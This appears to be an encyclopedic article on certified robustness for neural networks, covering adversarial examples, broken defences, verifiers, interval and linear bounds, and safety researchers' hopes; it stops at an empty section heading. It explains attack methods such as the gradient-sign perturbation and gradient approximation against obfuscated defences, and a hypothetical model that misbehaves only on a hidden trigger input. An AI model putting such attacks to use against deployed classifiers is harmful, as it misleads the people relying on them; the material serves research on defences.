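# Certified robustness: the hopes for provable guarantees and what came of them

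## What a robustness certificate promises

Certified robustness is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to prove, for a given neural network and input, that no small change to the input can alter the network's answer. Researchers call this proof a certificate. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, programs that score a picture against a fixed list of classes and answer with the highest-scoring class. Researchers wanted such proofs because they had found that classifiers were easy to fool and that it was very hard to show that a classifier could withstand every attack.

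### Adversarial examples and the defences that failed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed the colour values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the altered one a gibbon.

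The method takes one line. For each colour value, calculus gives the direction in which a small change raises the network's error J, and the attacker moves every value a distance ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Changing one colour value by a small step ε has little effect, but a photograph has over a hundred thousand of them. If the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, the steps together shift the sum by ε·m·n, which grows with the size of the picture. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels itself out. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation, and researchers still disagree about how much of the phenomenon it covers. The weakness has lasted. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used attack techniques about a decade old to mislead leading commercial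 models from several companies with subtly altered images.

For years, the usual way to judge a defence was to run the known attacks against it and count how many inputs the network still classified correctly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference, all of which were supposed to hold against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven seemed strong only because they happened to disrupt the gradient, the slope information that attacks follow. This made misclassified inputs harder to find but did not remove them.

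One of the seven defences recoded each colour value as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. The recoded values change in steps, which left the standard attacks with no useful slope to follow. Athalye and colleagues kept the recoding when computing the network's answer but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the slope. Accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 30%, which was worse than the same training method achieved without the recoding. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random, and its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Averaging the slope over the random choices reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed in part. Adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst alterations an attack can find, was one of the two defences that withstood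 the attacks.

Better testing habits did not end the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen more published defences whose inventors had tried to design attacks against them. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) described defences that add decoy classes to a network. Standard attacks steer the image into a decoy, where it does no harm, and so overstate the network's robustness.

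Testing is not enough to show that a model is secure, because an attacker needs only one way in and a defender has to rule out all of them. Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that finding n failures shows there are at least n, while security requires some assurance that there are at most n.

### The perturbation ball

Proving anything about "small alterations" requires a definition of "small". The threat model defines which changes the attacker may make. For pictures, it is nearly always a limit on distance. A network receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255 that researchers usually divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. The perturbation ball around a picture x is the set of all pictures x′ within a distance ε of x, where ε is called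 the radius. The ball's shape depends on the norm, which is the measure of distance used.

Under the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, the distance between two pictures is the largest change in any one value:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Each colour value may change by at most ε, and all of them may change at once. A radius of ε = 8/255 allows changes of up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. On most pictures this is invisible or looks like faint speckle.

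The Euclidean norm, ℓ₂, is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A bound on this norm limits the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand by 8.

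What a radius means therefore depends on the size of the picture, and four test sets recur in this field:

- MNIST consists of handwritten digits in grey, 28 × 28 pixels, with ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels, also in ten classes.
- Tiny ImageNet has colour photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, in 200 classes.
- ImageNet has full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers usually crop to 224 × 224 pixels.

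For the maximum norm, the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. With 17 permitted settings for each, a ball of radius 8/255 contains about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different image files, too many to check one by one. Radii under different norms are not directly comparable. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 photograph by a single step of 1/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.5, which is outside a Euclidean ball of radius 1.0. Whether balls this small are relevant to real attackers is disputed (see "The case that certificates protect against the wrong thing").

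### The certificate itself

Write f(x)ᵢ for the score that the network gives to class i, and F(x) for the class with the top score. A certificate of radius ε at the picture x is a proof that

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, restates this in terms of margins. Let y be the class the network gives to x. For each rival class, the minimum margin is the smallest value, anywhere in the ball, of the score of y minus the score of the rival. If every minimum margin is above zero, the network gives class y to every picture in the ball.

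A small example shows how a proof can cover every point in a ball without checking each one. Suppose a picture has three values, x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the "cat" score minus the "dog" score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 1. The margin at x is 0.3, so the answer is "cat". An attacker limited to ε = 0.03 in the maximum norm reduces the margin most by lowering the first and third values and raising the second. The margin then falls by 0.03 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.18 to 0.12, so the certificate holds. It would hold for any radius below 0.05, but at 0.05 the attacker can reduce the margin to zero, so no method could certify a larger radius for this picture. A deep network applies a nonlinear function at every layer, so adding up weights no longer gives the worst case; "The case for training against computed worst-case bounds" explains how researchers bound it.

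The definition requires the network's answer to stay the same throughout the ball, but it doesn't require that answer to be correct. If a network classifies an image of a cat as a dog, and does the same for every other input in the ball around that image, the certificate is still valid.

### What a verifier can and cannot settle

The program that looks for the proof is called a verifier, and it may answer "stable", "unstable" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the usual definitions in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is sound if every input it declares stable is stable. It is complete if it declares every stable input stable. Either property is easy to achieve on its own. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that runs an attack and answers "stable" whenever the attack fails is complete. People judged the broken defences in more or less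 the second way. A certificate needs soundness but not completeness. If a sound verifier is also complete, any input without a proof has a counterexample, which is a picture in the ball that changes the classifier's answer.

That promise assumes unlimited time. Exact verification is hard in a precise sense (see "Whether loose bounds are a temporary obstacle"), and in practice time is limited. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A typical property is stability around one picture at one radius. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, running out of time earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when two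 tools disagree, they check the claimed counterexample by running the network on it.

Most verifiers are deterministic, so their certificates hold without exception if the reasoning behind them is sound. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote, gives a probabilistic certificate. Cohen and colleagues set their procedure to have at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that was too large. This chance comes from the procedure's random draws, so an attacker cannot raise it above 0.1% by choosing a difficult picture.

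Rounding can also undermine soundness. Proofs usually assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0. Since rounding depends on the order of operations, the same network can give different outputs on different hardware. Szász and colleagues used this to build networks that behave well in theory but misbehave on a particular kind of machine, and every verifier they tested failed to detect the problem. Rounding can also affect the certifying software. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a published certifier that calculated that the output of a toy network with tiny weights could not change, when a very small change to the input could flip the answer. Both demonstrations rely on networks made for the purpose, so they are more a reason to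 worry about a hostile supplier than to distrust the accuracy figures in the literature.

### From one picture to a model

A certificate covers only one picture and the ball around it. Nobody can list in advance all the pictures a classifier will be given, so people who call a model "certifiably robust" are summarising many separate proofs, usually as a percentage of a test set.

Another way to use certificates is to run the verifier on each picture as it arrives and refuse to answer if the verifier finds no proof. This works even if an attacker has already altered the picture, because if the altered picture lies within ε of the original, the original also lies within ε of the altered one, and a certificate around either covers both. But the check has to be fast, and the user has to put up with refusals.

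Three percentages appear throughout the literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the strongest attacks anyone tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves stability at the stated radius. Ten imaginary test pictures show how they come apart:

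| Pictures | Unaltered answer | Strongest attack tried | Verifier | Truth within the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | fails | proves stability | stable |
| 5 | right | fails | undecided | stable |
| 6 | right | fails | undecided | a successful alteration exists, still unfound |
| 7–8 | right | succeeds | no proof | unstable |
| 9 | wrong | not needed | no proof | unstable |
| 10 | wrong | not needed | proves stability | stable, and wrong |

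Clean accuracy is 80%, empirical robust accuracy is 60% and certified accuracy is 40%. The true robust accuracy, calculated from the last column, is 50%, but in practice no one would know that column's values.

The empirical figure is an upper limit on true robustness. A successful attack proves that a picture is not robust, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, so the pictures that survive include all the robust ones and perhaps some, like picture 6, that a better attack would break. The certified figure is a lower limit, because every picture with a sound proof is robust but the verifier may have missed other robust pictures, like picture 5. A better attack can lower the empirical figure and a better verifier can raise the certified one without any change to the network.

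Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove that accuracy on new pictures from the same source cannot fall below the certified accuracy over that source under any attacker who stays inside the ball, provided that the true class never changes within a ball. A test set only estimates this certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures, at 110 seconds each, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points when the certified accuracy is near one half.

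The gap between the two limits can be very large. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. They trained the first with adversarial training and the second with certified training, which adds a computed bound on the worst case to the quantity that training reduces.

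| Network | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Certified training | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The second network's true robust accuracy lies in a range less than one percentage point wide, but its clean accuracy is almost twenty points lower than the first's. The first network's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere below 42%. The "about 0%" figure is also uncertain because it comes from a small sample. Melis and colleagues tried the first ten pictures, allowed 1,000 seconds for each and obtained no proofs. If a quarter of the network's pictures were provable within that time, a sample of ten would still yield no proofs about once in eighteen tries.

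## What researchers and safety writers hoped for

Two groups had hopes for certified robustness, most of which date from between June 2017 and August 2019. Machine-learning researchers wanted to stop losing to attackers. Writers on AI safety wanted assurance that a very capable future system would never fail disastrously, even on an input nobody had thought to try. People in both groups had doubts, and nearly all of them attached conditions to their hopes.

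### An end to the arms race

Goodfellow and Papernot argued for proofs in June 2017. They thought testing was good enough for the moment, because existing models broke so easily that a few attacks would expose them. Once defences improved, attacks might miss the remaining flaws, and researchers would need another way to judge a defence. They wanted a guarantee that would describe the whole set of inputs a model handles correctly. They wrote that it would "almost certainly be grounded in formal verification", the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits.

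Goodfellow and Papernot did not think the field was close to provable guarantees. Verification of neural networks was "in its infancy." The first tool, from 2010, had worked only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. A later tool could handle ImageNet classifiers, but it assumed that only some of the units mattered for any given picture, and an attacker could exploit the units it ignored. Goodfellow and Papernot also acknowledged that the project might be impossible, because a verifier would have nothing to prove if no model can be both accurate and fully robust. In that case, they thought, researchers might have to settle for partial methods closer to testing, such as fuzzing, which bombards a program with unusual inputs.

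Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, was more emphatic three months later. In his workshop slides *Provably Secure Machine Learning* (2017), he wrote that "Proofs break the arms race, provide absolute security", and added directly underneath, "for a given threat model". He listed the attacks and defences of the previous few years, ending with a new version of adversarial training and the question of whether this network was finally secure. A single proof would settle that question, and he commented on the list, "1 proof = 3 years of research".

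Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, called the arms race between attacks and defenses untenable. They considered the attackers the winners because fooling a classifier even once can do serious harm. They trained a classifier of MNIST digits and proved that no attack within a radius of 0.1 in the maximum norm, including attacks not yet invented, could raise its test error above 5.8%.

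### Why safety writers took an interest

The AI safety community often assumed that systems would become robust without special effort as they grew more capable and general, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in February 2018 that good average performance would not be enough, because a powerful system could do irreversible damage in a single failure. Aligning an AI system means getting it to try to do what people want. Christiano thought this might prove impossible for systems built with current methods, and that the difficulty of guaranteeing worst-case behaviour was one of the most likely reasons.

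Adversarial training, in which an attack searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, was an obvious candidate. Christiano worried that the search would always stop too early. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. The tenth takes about 17 minutes and the thirtieth takes 34 years, but a system in wide use will meet far more situations than its trainers can generate, and may encounter failures the search didn't reach.

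Paul Christiano described a harder case in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. A model might misbehave only when its input passes a check that is easy to perform but hard to satisfy. For example, the input might have to contain the prime factors of an enormous number. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but the trainers can't find them, so they never produce the input and training never removes the behaviour. Verification might help because trainers can use it to require good behaviour on "pseudo-inputs", mathematical stand-ins for inputs that nobody can construct.

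Christiano was still optimistic about this approach. He said that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with a much gloomier view of AI risk, were sure it would fail because it did not address the essence of the problem. He did not think they had shown what that essence was. This is his account of the disagreement, and AI Impacts did not ask the institute's researchers about it in that conversation.

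### Whether proofs could reach large networks

In the most common kind of network, each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input. An exact verifier has to check the possible combinations of these states, and each unit whose state it can't determine in advance may double the number of combinations. Steinhardt reported that Reluplex, an exact tool from 2017, took between one second and four hours to check robustness on networks of 300 units.

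Wong and Kolter avoided the doubling by accepting bounds that might be too pessimistic (see "The case for training against computed worst-case bounds"). They argued that because the computation their method required was not "fundamentally combinatorial", it had "some chance of success even in large networks". Their caution was justified, since training the digit classifier took five hours on one graphics processor and needed between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training. The method had to send a separate signal through the network for every value in the picture, and more for many of the hidden units. An MNIST digit has 784 values, while a cropped ImageNet photograph has 150,528. Wong and Kolter called ImageNet "completely infeasible" for the method as it stood, and suggested shrinking the picture early in the network or estimating the bounds from random projections.

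Methods differed greatly in how much error they could rule out. Wong and Kolter proved a limit of 5.8% on MNIST, while the only other such guarantee they knew of, from concurrent work by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, gave a limit of 35%. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then reported in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* that a much simpler method, interval bound propagation, gave strong results "contrary to prior belief". The method passes a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network. It lowered the best provable error rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The team expected the next advances to come from learning better geometric shapes to enclose a network's possible outputs.

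Kohli and colleagues conceded that verification algorithms did not scale easily to modern networks, some of which already had hundreds of millions of parameters. They expected that people would find it harder to design suitable tests and proofs by hand as systems grew more complex. They hoped AI could take over part of that work, which would allow the process to be "bootstrapped to scale". They presented this as a direction for research and had no results yet.

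Christiano saw some hope on this point because developers can train a network to be easy to verify, instead of trying to verify whatever ordinary training produces. They can also choose to prove only an "easy" property, one that the network satisfies with room to spare. Under those conditions he thought verification was "not clearly doomed", though he described himself as an outsider who did not work on these techniques.

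Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suspected that verification would still take too much computation to be practical. A verifier has to query both the model and the specification, the precise statement of what the model should do. His intuition was that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training, and that the ratio would get worse in more complex environments. Christiano answered that this depended on the property. If even an untrained network has the property, or every network is close to one that does, while the task takes nearly all of the model's capacity, verification might add little to the computation needed for training. Shah agreed that his objection did not always hold and so was not a clear obstruction. Neither of them had measurements. Christiano's reply also applies only to properties that meet one of his conditions, and the robustness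 of image classifiers does not look like one of them, since ordinary training reliably fails to produce it.

Pushmeet Kohli, who led the DeepMind team, gave the most confident account of how verification could scale, in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). He said that nobody could check the inputs one at a time, but a verifier can check infinitely many together if it can describe the space that contains them, just as six flat surfaces enclose every point in a room.

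Kohli saw no fundamental technical barrier, and he took encouragement from ordinary software. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop, yet engineers have tools that prove many useful programs will. He thought neural networks might even be easier to analyse in one respect, because they consist of simple units that behave in known ways, while conventional programs mix many kinds of operation. He was more guarded about models other than classifiers. Asking infinitely many questions at once was hard but manageable for simple models, and his team was still exploring what it would mean for agents that learn by trial and error or for models that turn one sequence into another.

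In 2017, Steinhardt pointed out a weakness in the comparison with software. Engineers can design conventional software to be secure, and a proof can make use of that design. A neural network learns from data and has no explicit design, however simple its units are. Steinhardt's answer was to train the network against the certificate itself, which gives the developer back some control. Christiano meant the same thing when he spoke of training a model to be easy to verify. This kind of training doesn't help with a large model that has already been trained in the ordinary way. A later talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objected that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle.

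### What the proofs would be about

Even the most hopeful of these researchers knew that stability within a small ball was a stand-in for what they really wanted. Goodfellow and Papernot called the balls "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". People agree that a very small ball contains only pictures of the same thing, but the full set of pictures that deserve the same answer is presumably larger, with an irregular shape that nobody knows how to write down. Wong and Kolter gave examples of attacks outside the ball: specially made glasses that defeat face recognition, and simple rotations that fool image classifiers. Steinhardt ended his slides by asking whether researchers were verifying the right thing. The properties people care about, he suggested, are more like "my car won't crash" or "my newsfeed won't disseminate propaganda". (For later versions of this criticism, see "The case that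 certificates protect against the wrong thing".)

Christiano thought specification was a worse problem than complexity. At first sight it looked to him like an "unfixable deal-breaker", because nobody can write a formula for catastrophic behaviour in general. He proposed three ways round it:

- Use a slow, trustworthy judge as the specification. The judge would be a model of a human overseer, too slow for everyday use, and verification would show that a fast model never does anything the judge would reject.
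- Build the judge in stages. If developers trust a model of a weak overseer, they can combine many calls to it into a stronger overseer, verify a new model against that, and repeat. They still need something trustworthy to start from, which might be possible if they restrict the first stage to a narrow range of questions.
- Do without a written specification. Give an attacker more freedom than any real attacker has, including inputs that could never occur, and extend a catastrophe detector so that it can judge those too. If the attacker still finds nothing, that is evidence that no real input causes a catastrophe, although the assurance would be statistical and not a proof in the usual sense.

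Christiano found none of the three satisfactory on its own. He expected partial solutions to both problems, which developers would have to combine with other techniques.

Shah agreed that specification looked like a deal-breaker for verification used alone. He granted that passing guarantees from one model to another could work in theory, but most verification methods rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification, and consulting a judge built on human oversight would take a lot of resources. The verifier would also have to generalize from a few of the judge's verdicts to every possible input. Christiano replied that running the judge would take only somewhat more resources than running the model, so verification should need only somewhat more as well. Shah accepted this and said he had probably been imagining a very fast model. Christiano's reply addresses the resources needed for each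 query, but it depends on developers having already turned the human overseer into a model they can trust, which Christiano had listed as an unsolved problem.

Kohli and colleagues defined specifications more broadly than most robustness researchers. They counted any behaviour that departs from a system's intended function as a bug, and they wanted to prove properties including safety constraints that prevent catastrophic failures and consistency with the laws of physics. They called small changes to images an excellent testbed but said that work on properties directly relevant to the real world had only begun. They hoped that systems would learn specifications from partial descriptions and feedback, because people often cannot state precisely what correct behaviour is.

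In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kohli called specification the more critical problem, saying "you can only verify what you can specify". A verifier can check a network's behavior against a concept expressed as an equation, but most concepts can't be expressed that way. A child told that a car is a thing with four wheels may point to a scooter that also has four wheels. People correct such mistakes by drawing on concepts they already share, and Kohli did not know whether a machine would share them. The difficulty was greatest for a general AI system, because a specification for a single task can use a limited vocabulary, while a system that can do anything would need a language for everything.

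Shah responded in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of AI safety research. He liked the comparison with software but thought it failed on this point. A faulty traffic light can do great harm, he argued, but engineers can probably write down the safety rules for it. Advanced AI's mistakes may be just as harmful, and nobody can write down the rules. Shah called this "a qualitative difference from previous problems we've faced". He acknowledged that Kohli had named learning specifications as a major research area, and said he was unsure why Kohli would see less of a difference from earlier problems. Shah's argument is the stronger one here, because Kohli's examples of progress in software all concern properties that engineers could already state, such as whether a program will stop.

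### What the proofs would cost in accuracy

Certified training makes a network easier to verify, but it also changes what the network learns. Wong and Kolter's certified network misread 1.80% of unaltered MNIST digits, compared with 1.07% for a conventionally trained network. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures in the same format, certified training raised the error on unaltered pictures from 9.36% to 21.73%. Wong and Kolter acknowledged that this was far from the best performance on standard benchmarks.

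Kohli rejected the idea that safety work holds back performance. He compared it to wearing a seat belt, which hardly matters on a drive of one kilometre but makes people more likely to arrive on a drive around the world. The comparison explains why a developer might accept some loss of performance, but it gives no reason to think the loss will be small. Goodfellow and Papernot had already pointed out that accuracy and robustness might conflict, because withstanding attacks may require a more complex model, which usually needs more data to learn well.

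### Hopes without dates

None of these people gave a date or a probability for any level of certified accuracy. When Wiblin asked Kohli how confident he was in his team's methods, Kohli replied that a question with an obvious answer would not be a good one for DeepMind. Christiano gave AI Impacts some estimates for alignment as a whole, including at least a one in three chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper in advance. He warned that he had made the numbers up and would give different ones if asked again.

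In a 2021 tournament, forecasters expected empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to reach 70.4% by June 2022, but the result was lower. This measure is related to certified accuracy, but it is the share of attacked images a model classifies correctly and involves no proof.

The statements from 2017 to 2019 were therefore hopes and research bets, so there is a limit to how strictly they can be scored. Working on a method with "some chance of success" can make sense even if it will probably fail, so a failure would not show that Wong and Kolter had judged badly. Later results can still show whether what they hoped for happened.

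### Five expectations

The hopes can be summarized as five testable expectations. Nobody named here committed to all five. The section "What came of the hopes" covers how each one turned out.

1. Proofs end the contest within their threat model. Steinhardt stated this most plainly. It fails if attackers keep finding ways to change certified answers while staying inside the ball.
2. Bounds tighten as methods improve. Certified accuracy should move closer to empirical robust accuracy at the same radius, and it should do so by rising. A gap that closes only because the network has become worse at withstanding attacks does not count.
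3. Certificates reach full-size models. Wong and Kolter had ImageNet in mind, and the natural extension is to the large models that companies actually use. The radius has to be big enough to matter.
4. The cost in accuracy becomes acceptable. What counts as acceptable depends on the use, but the difference in clean accuracy between a certified network and the best ordinary one is easy to measure, and it should shrink.
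5. Guarantees extend beyond small image changes to safety properties. Kohli and his colleagues hoped for this, and Christiano needed it. Someone would have to state precisely a property that matters for safety and then prove that a capable model has it.

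## The case for training against computed worst-case bounds

When a verifier can prove nothing about a network, the developer can look for a better verifier or change the network. In certified training, the developer changes the network by choosing a proof method fast enough to run at every training step, then training until the method succeeds on as many pictures as possible. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, suggested that a network could be trained to have provable properties, much as people can write a program with its proof in mind.

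### Why an upper bound is the safer target

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network is confidently wrong. For a network to be robust, its highest loss anywhere in the perturbation ball, called the worst-case loss, must be low. Exact verifiers are much too slow to compute the worst-case loss for every picture at every training step.

Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst point an attack finds, which can be lower than the true worst-case loss but never higher. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from MNIST. An attack that took 200 steps from each of ten random starting points failed to make a small network misclassify an eight, but an exhaustive search found an image within the same radius, 0.1, that the network classified as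 a two.

Raghunathan and colleagues argued that attacks that miss the worst case also distort training. The measured loss is lowest where the attack performs worst, so training can drift towards networks that defeat the attack without being robust. An upper bound may overestimate the worst-case loss, but training tends to move away from networks where the bound is too high. When training lowers the bound, it also lowers the limit on the true worst-case loss.

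### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to compute such a bound. The networks in question alternate two kinds of layer. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds constants b. A ReLU layer (short for rectified linear unit) turns every negative number into zero and leaves the others alone. IBP carries a range for every unit through these layers, in four steps:

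1. Each colour value in the ball lies between x − ε and x + ε. Record this range as a centre m = x and a half-width r = ε.
2. At a linear layer, the new centre is Wm + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| is the table of weights with the minus signs removed.
3. At a ReLU layer, convert the range back to its two ends and apply the ReLU to each. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so the ends of the old range give the ends of the new one.
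4. At the output, take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still wins, the picture has a certificate.

Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −3, and its two inputs have centres 0.5 and 0.4, each with a half-width of 0.1. Their weighted sum has centre 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2 and half-width 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it lies between −0.7 and 0.3. After the ReLU, the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.3.

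The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, once for the centres and once for the half-widths. Gowal and colleagues also tightened the last step by merging the subtraction of class scores into the final linear layer and computing the range of the margin directly. Suppose the "cat" score is 2h and the "dog" score is h, for a unit h between 0 and 1. If the two scores have separate ranges, the worst case is a cat score of 0 and a dog score of 1, so "dog" wins. Subtracting the scores first leaves a margin of h, which is never negative.

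The ranges can still become very wide, because positive and negative weights partly cancel in the centre, while the half-widths only add up at every layer. Wong and Kolter measured the effect on a small untrained network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 units. Its first output varied only between 1.81 and 1.85 over the ball, while the interval method gave a range from −11.68 to 13.47. They called such bounds "essentially vacuous" and of no particular use for robust classification.

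### Training with intervals

A developer who trains with IBP computes two sets of scores for each picture: the ordinary ones, and the worst-case ones from step 4. The same loss function ℓ applies to both, and training reduces a mixture:

L = κ · ℓ(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores)

The coefficient κ sets the importance of clean accuracy relative to the bound during training. Every operation in the bound has a usable slope, so standard training can compute how to change each network weight to narrow the ranges.

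Starting at the full radius does not work because the ranges in an untrained network are so wide that the worst-case scores provide little useful signal for training. Gowal and colleagues began with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training, then slowly raised ε and lowered κ, usually to one half. On CIFAR-10, they used ordinary training for the first 5,000 of 100,000 steps, then gradually raised the radius over the next 50,000 to 10% above the one they wanted to certify. Without the gradual increase on MNIST, at a radius of 0.4, no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the score for answering "1" to every test image.

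### An example that defeats intervals

A network with a single input shows what IBP loses. Let x lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the margin of the correct class over its rival be

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For any x, one of the two ReLU units is zero and the other equals |x|. The margin is therefore 1.5 − |x|, which is never less than 0.5, so the network's answer is stable.

IBP starts with centre 0 and half-width 1. The first unit receives x and the second receives −x, so both have inputs between −1 and 1 and outputs between 0 and 1. In IBP's worst case, both outputs equal 1 and the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is below zero, so IBP gives no certificate.

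The first unit outputs 1 only when x = 1, and the second only when x = −1, so no x makes both output 1. IBP stores a separate range for each unit and does not record that both depend on the same x. Its worst case is therefore a combination that the network can never produce.

### The triangle relaxation

Wong and Kolter kept the connection between each unit's input and its output. Write z for the input of a ReLU and h for its output, and suppose that z lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If both limits are positive, h equals z, and if both are negative, h is zero. Neither case needs any approximation. If l is negative and u positive, the graph of h against z is a line with a bend at zero, and Wong and Kolter replaced it with three conditions:

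- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together these describe a triangle with two sides along the bent line and a third joining the line's ends. The triangle contains every pair (z, h) that the unit can produce and some that it can't.

All the conditions are now linear, so finding the smallest margin is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that software can solve exactly. The program covers every output the network can produce for the allowed inputs, plus some it can't, so its minimum is never higher than the true one. If the minimum is positive against every rival class, it is a certificate that no allowed change to the input can change the prediction.

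In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units. By the third condition, the first output is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at most (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1 for every x, so the margin is at least 0.5. The triangle relaxation therefore certifies the picture that IBP could not, and its bound here is exact.

### A bound from one backward pass

A linear program for every picture and every rival class would be too slow for training. Wong and Kolter avoided solving it by using duality. Every linear program that looks for a minimum has a companion problem, the dual, that looks for a maximum. Any permitted solution of the dual, good or bad, has a value no higher than the original minimum. This puts three quantities in order:

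value of any permitted dual solution ≤ minimum of the linear program ≤ true minimum margin

If the lower bound given by a feasible dual solution is positive, the true worst-case margin is positive too. A badly chosen dual solution may fail to certify an input that a better one would certify, but it can't produce a false certificate.

For this network, the dual amounts to a calculation that works back from the margin to the picture. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. If a unit's weight is negative, a high output would lower the margin, so the calculation replaces the output with the top side of the unit's triangle. If the weight is positive, a low output would lower the margin, so the calculation uses a line below the bend, h ≥ αz, which holds for any α from 0 to 1. These replacements bound the margin from below by a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.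 Repeating this step for each earlier layer leaves a weighted sum of the picture's own values, and the signs of those weights give the worst alteration.

In the example, both units have negative weights, so the backward pass gives

1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2

The two terms in x cancel, leaving 0.5. The cancellation is possible because the pass follows both units back to the x they share.

Searching for the best α for every unit would take extra work, so Wong and Kolter fixed it at u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's top side. With that choice, the pass is almost the same as backpropagation, the backward calculation that ordinary training uses to adjust a network's weights. The pass also needs the limits l and u for every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter obtained these by treating each hidden unit in turn as if it were the margin, starting with the first layer. This step required the most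 computation.

Training against the bound also made it tighter. The triangle adds impossible values only for units that are on for some inputs in the ball and off for others. Few such units remained in Wong and Kolter's trained MNIST network, and about 90% of the units in its third hidden layer stayed off across the whole ball.

### The semidefinite bound

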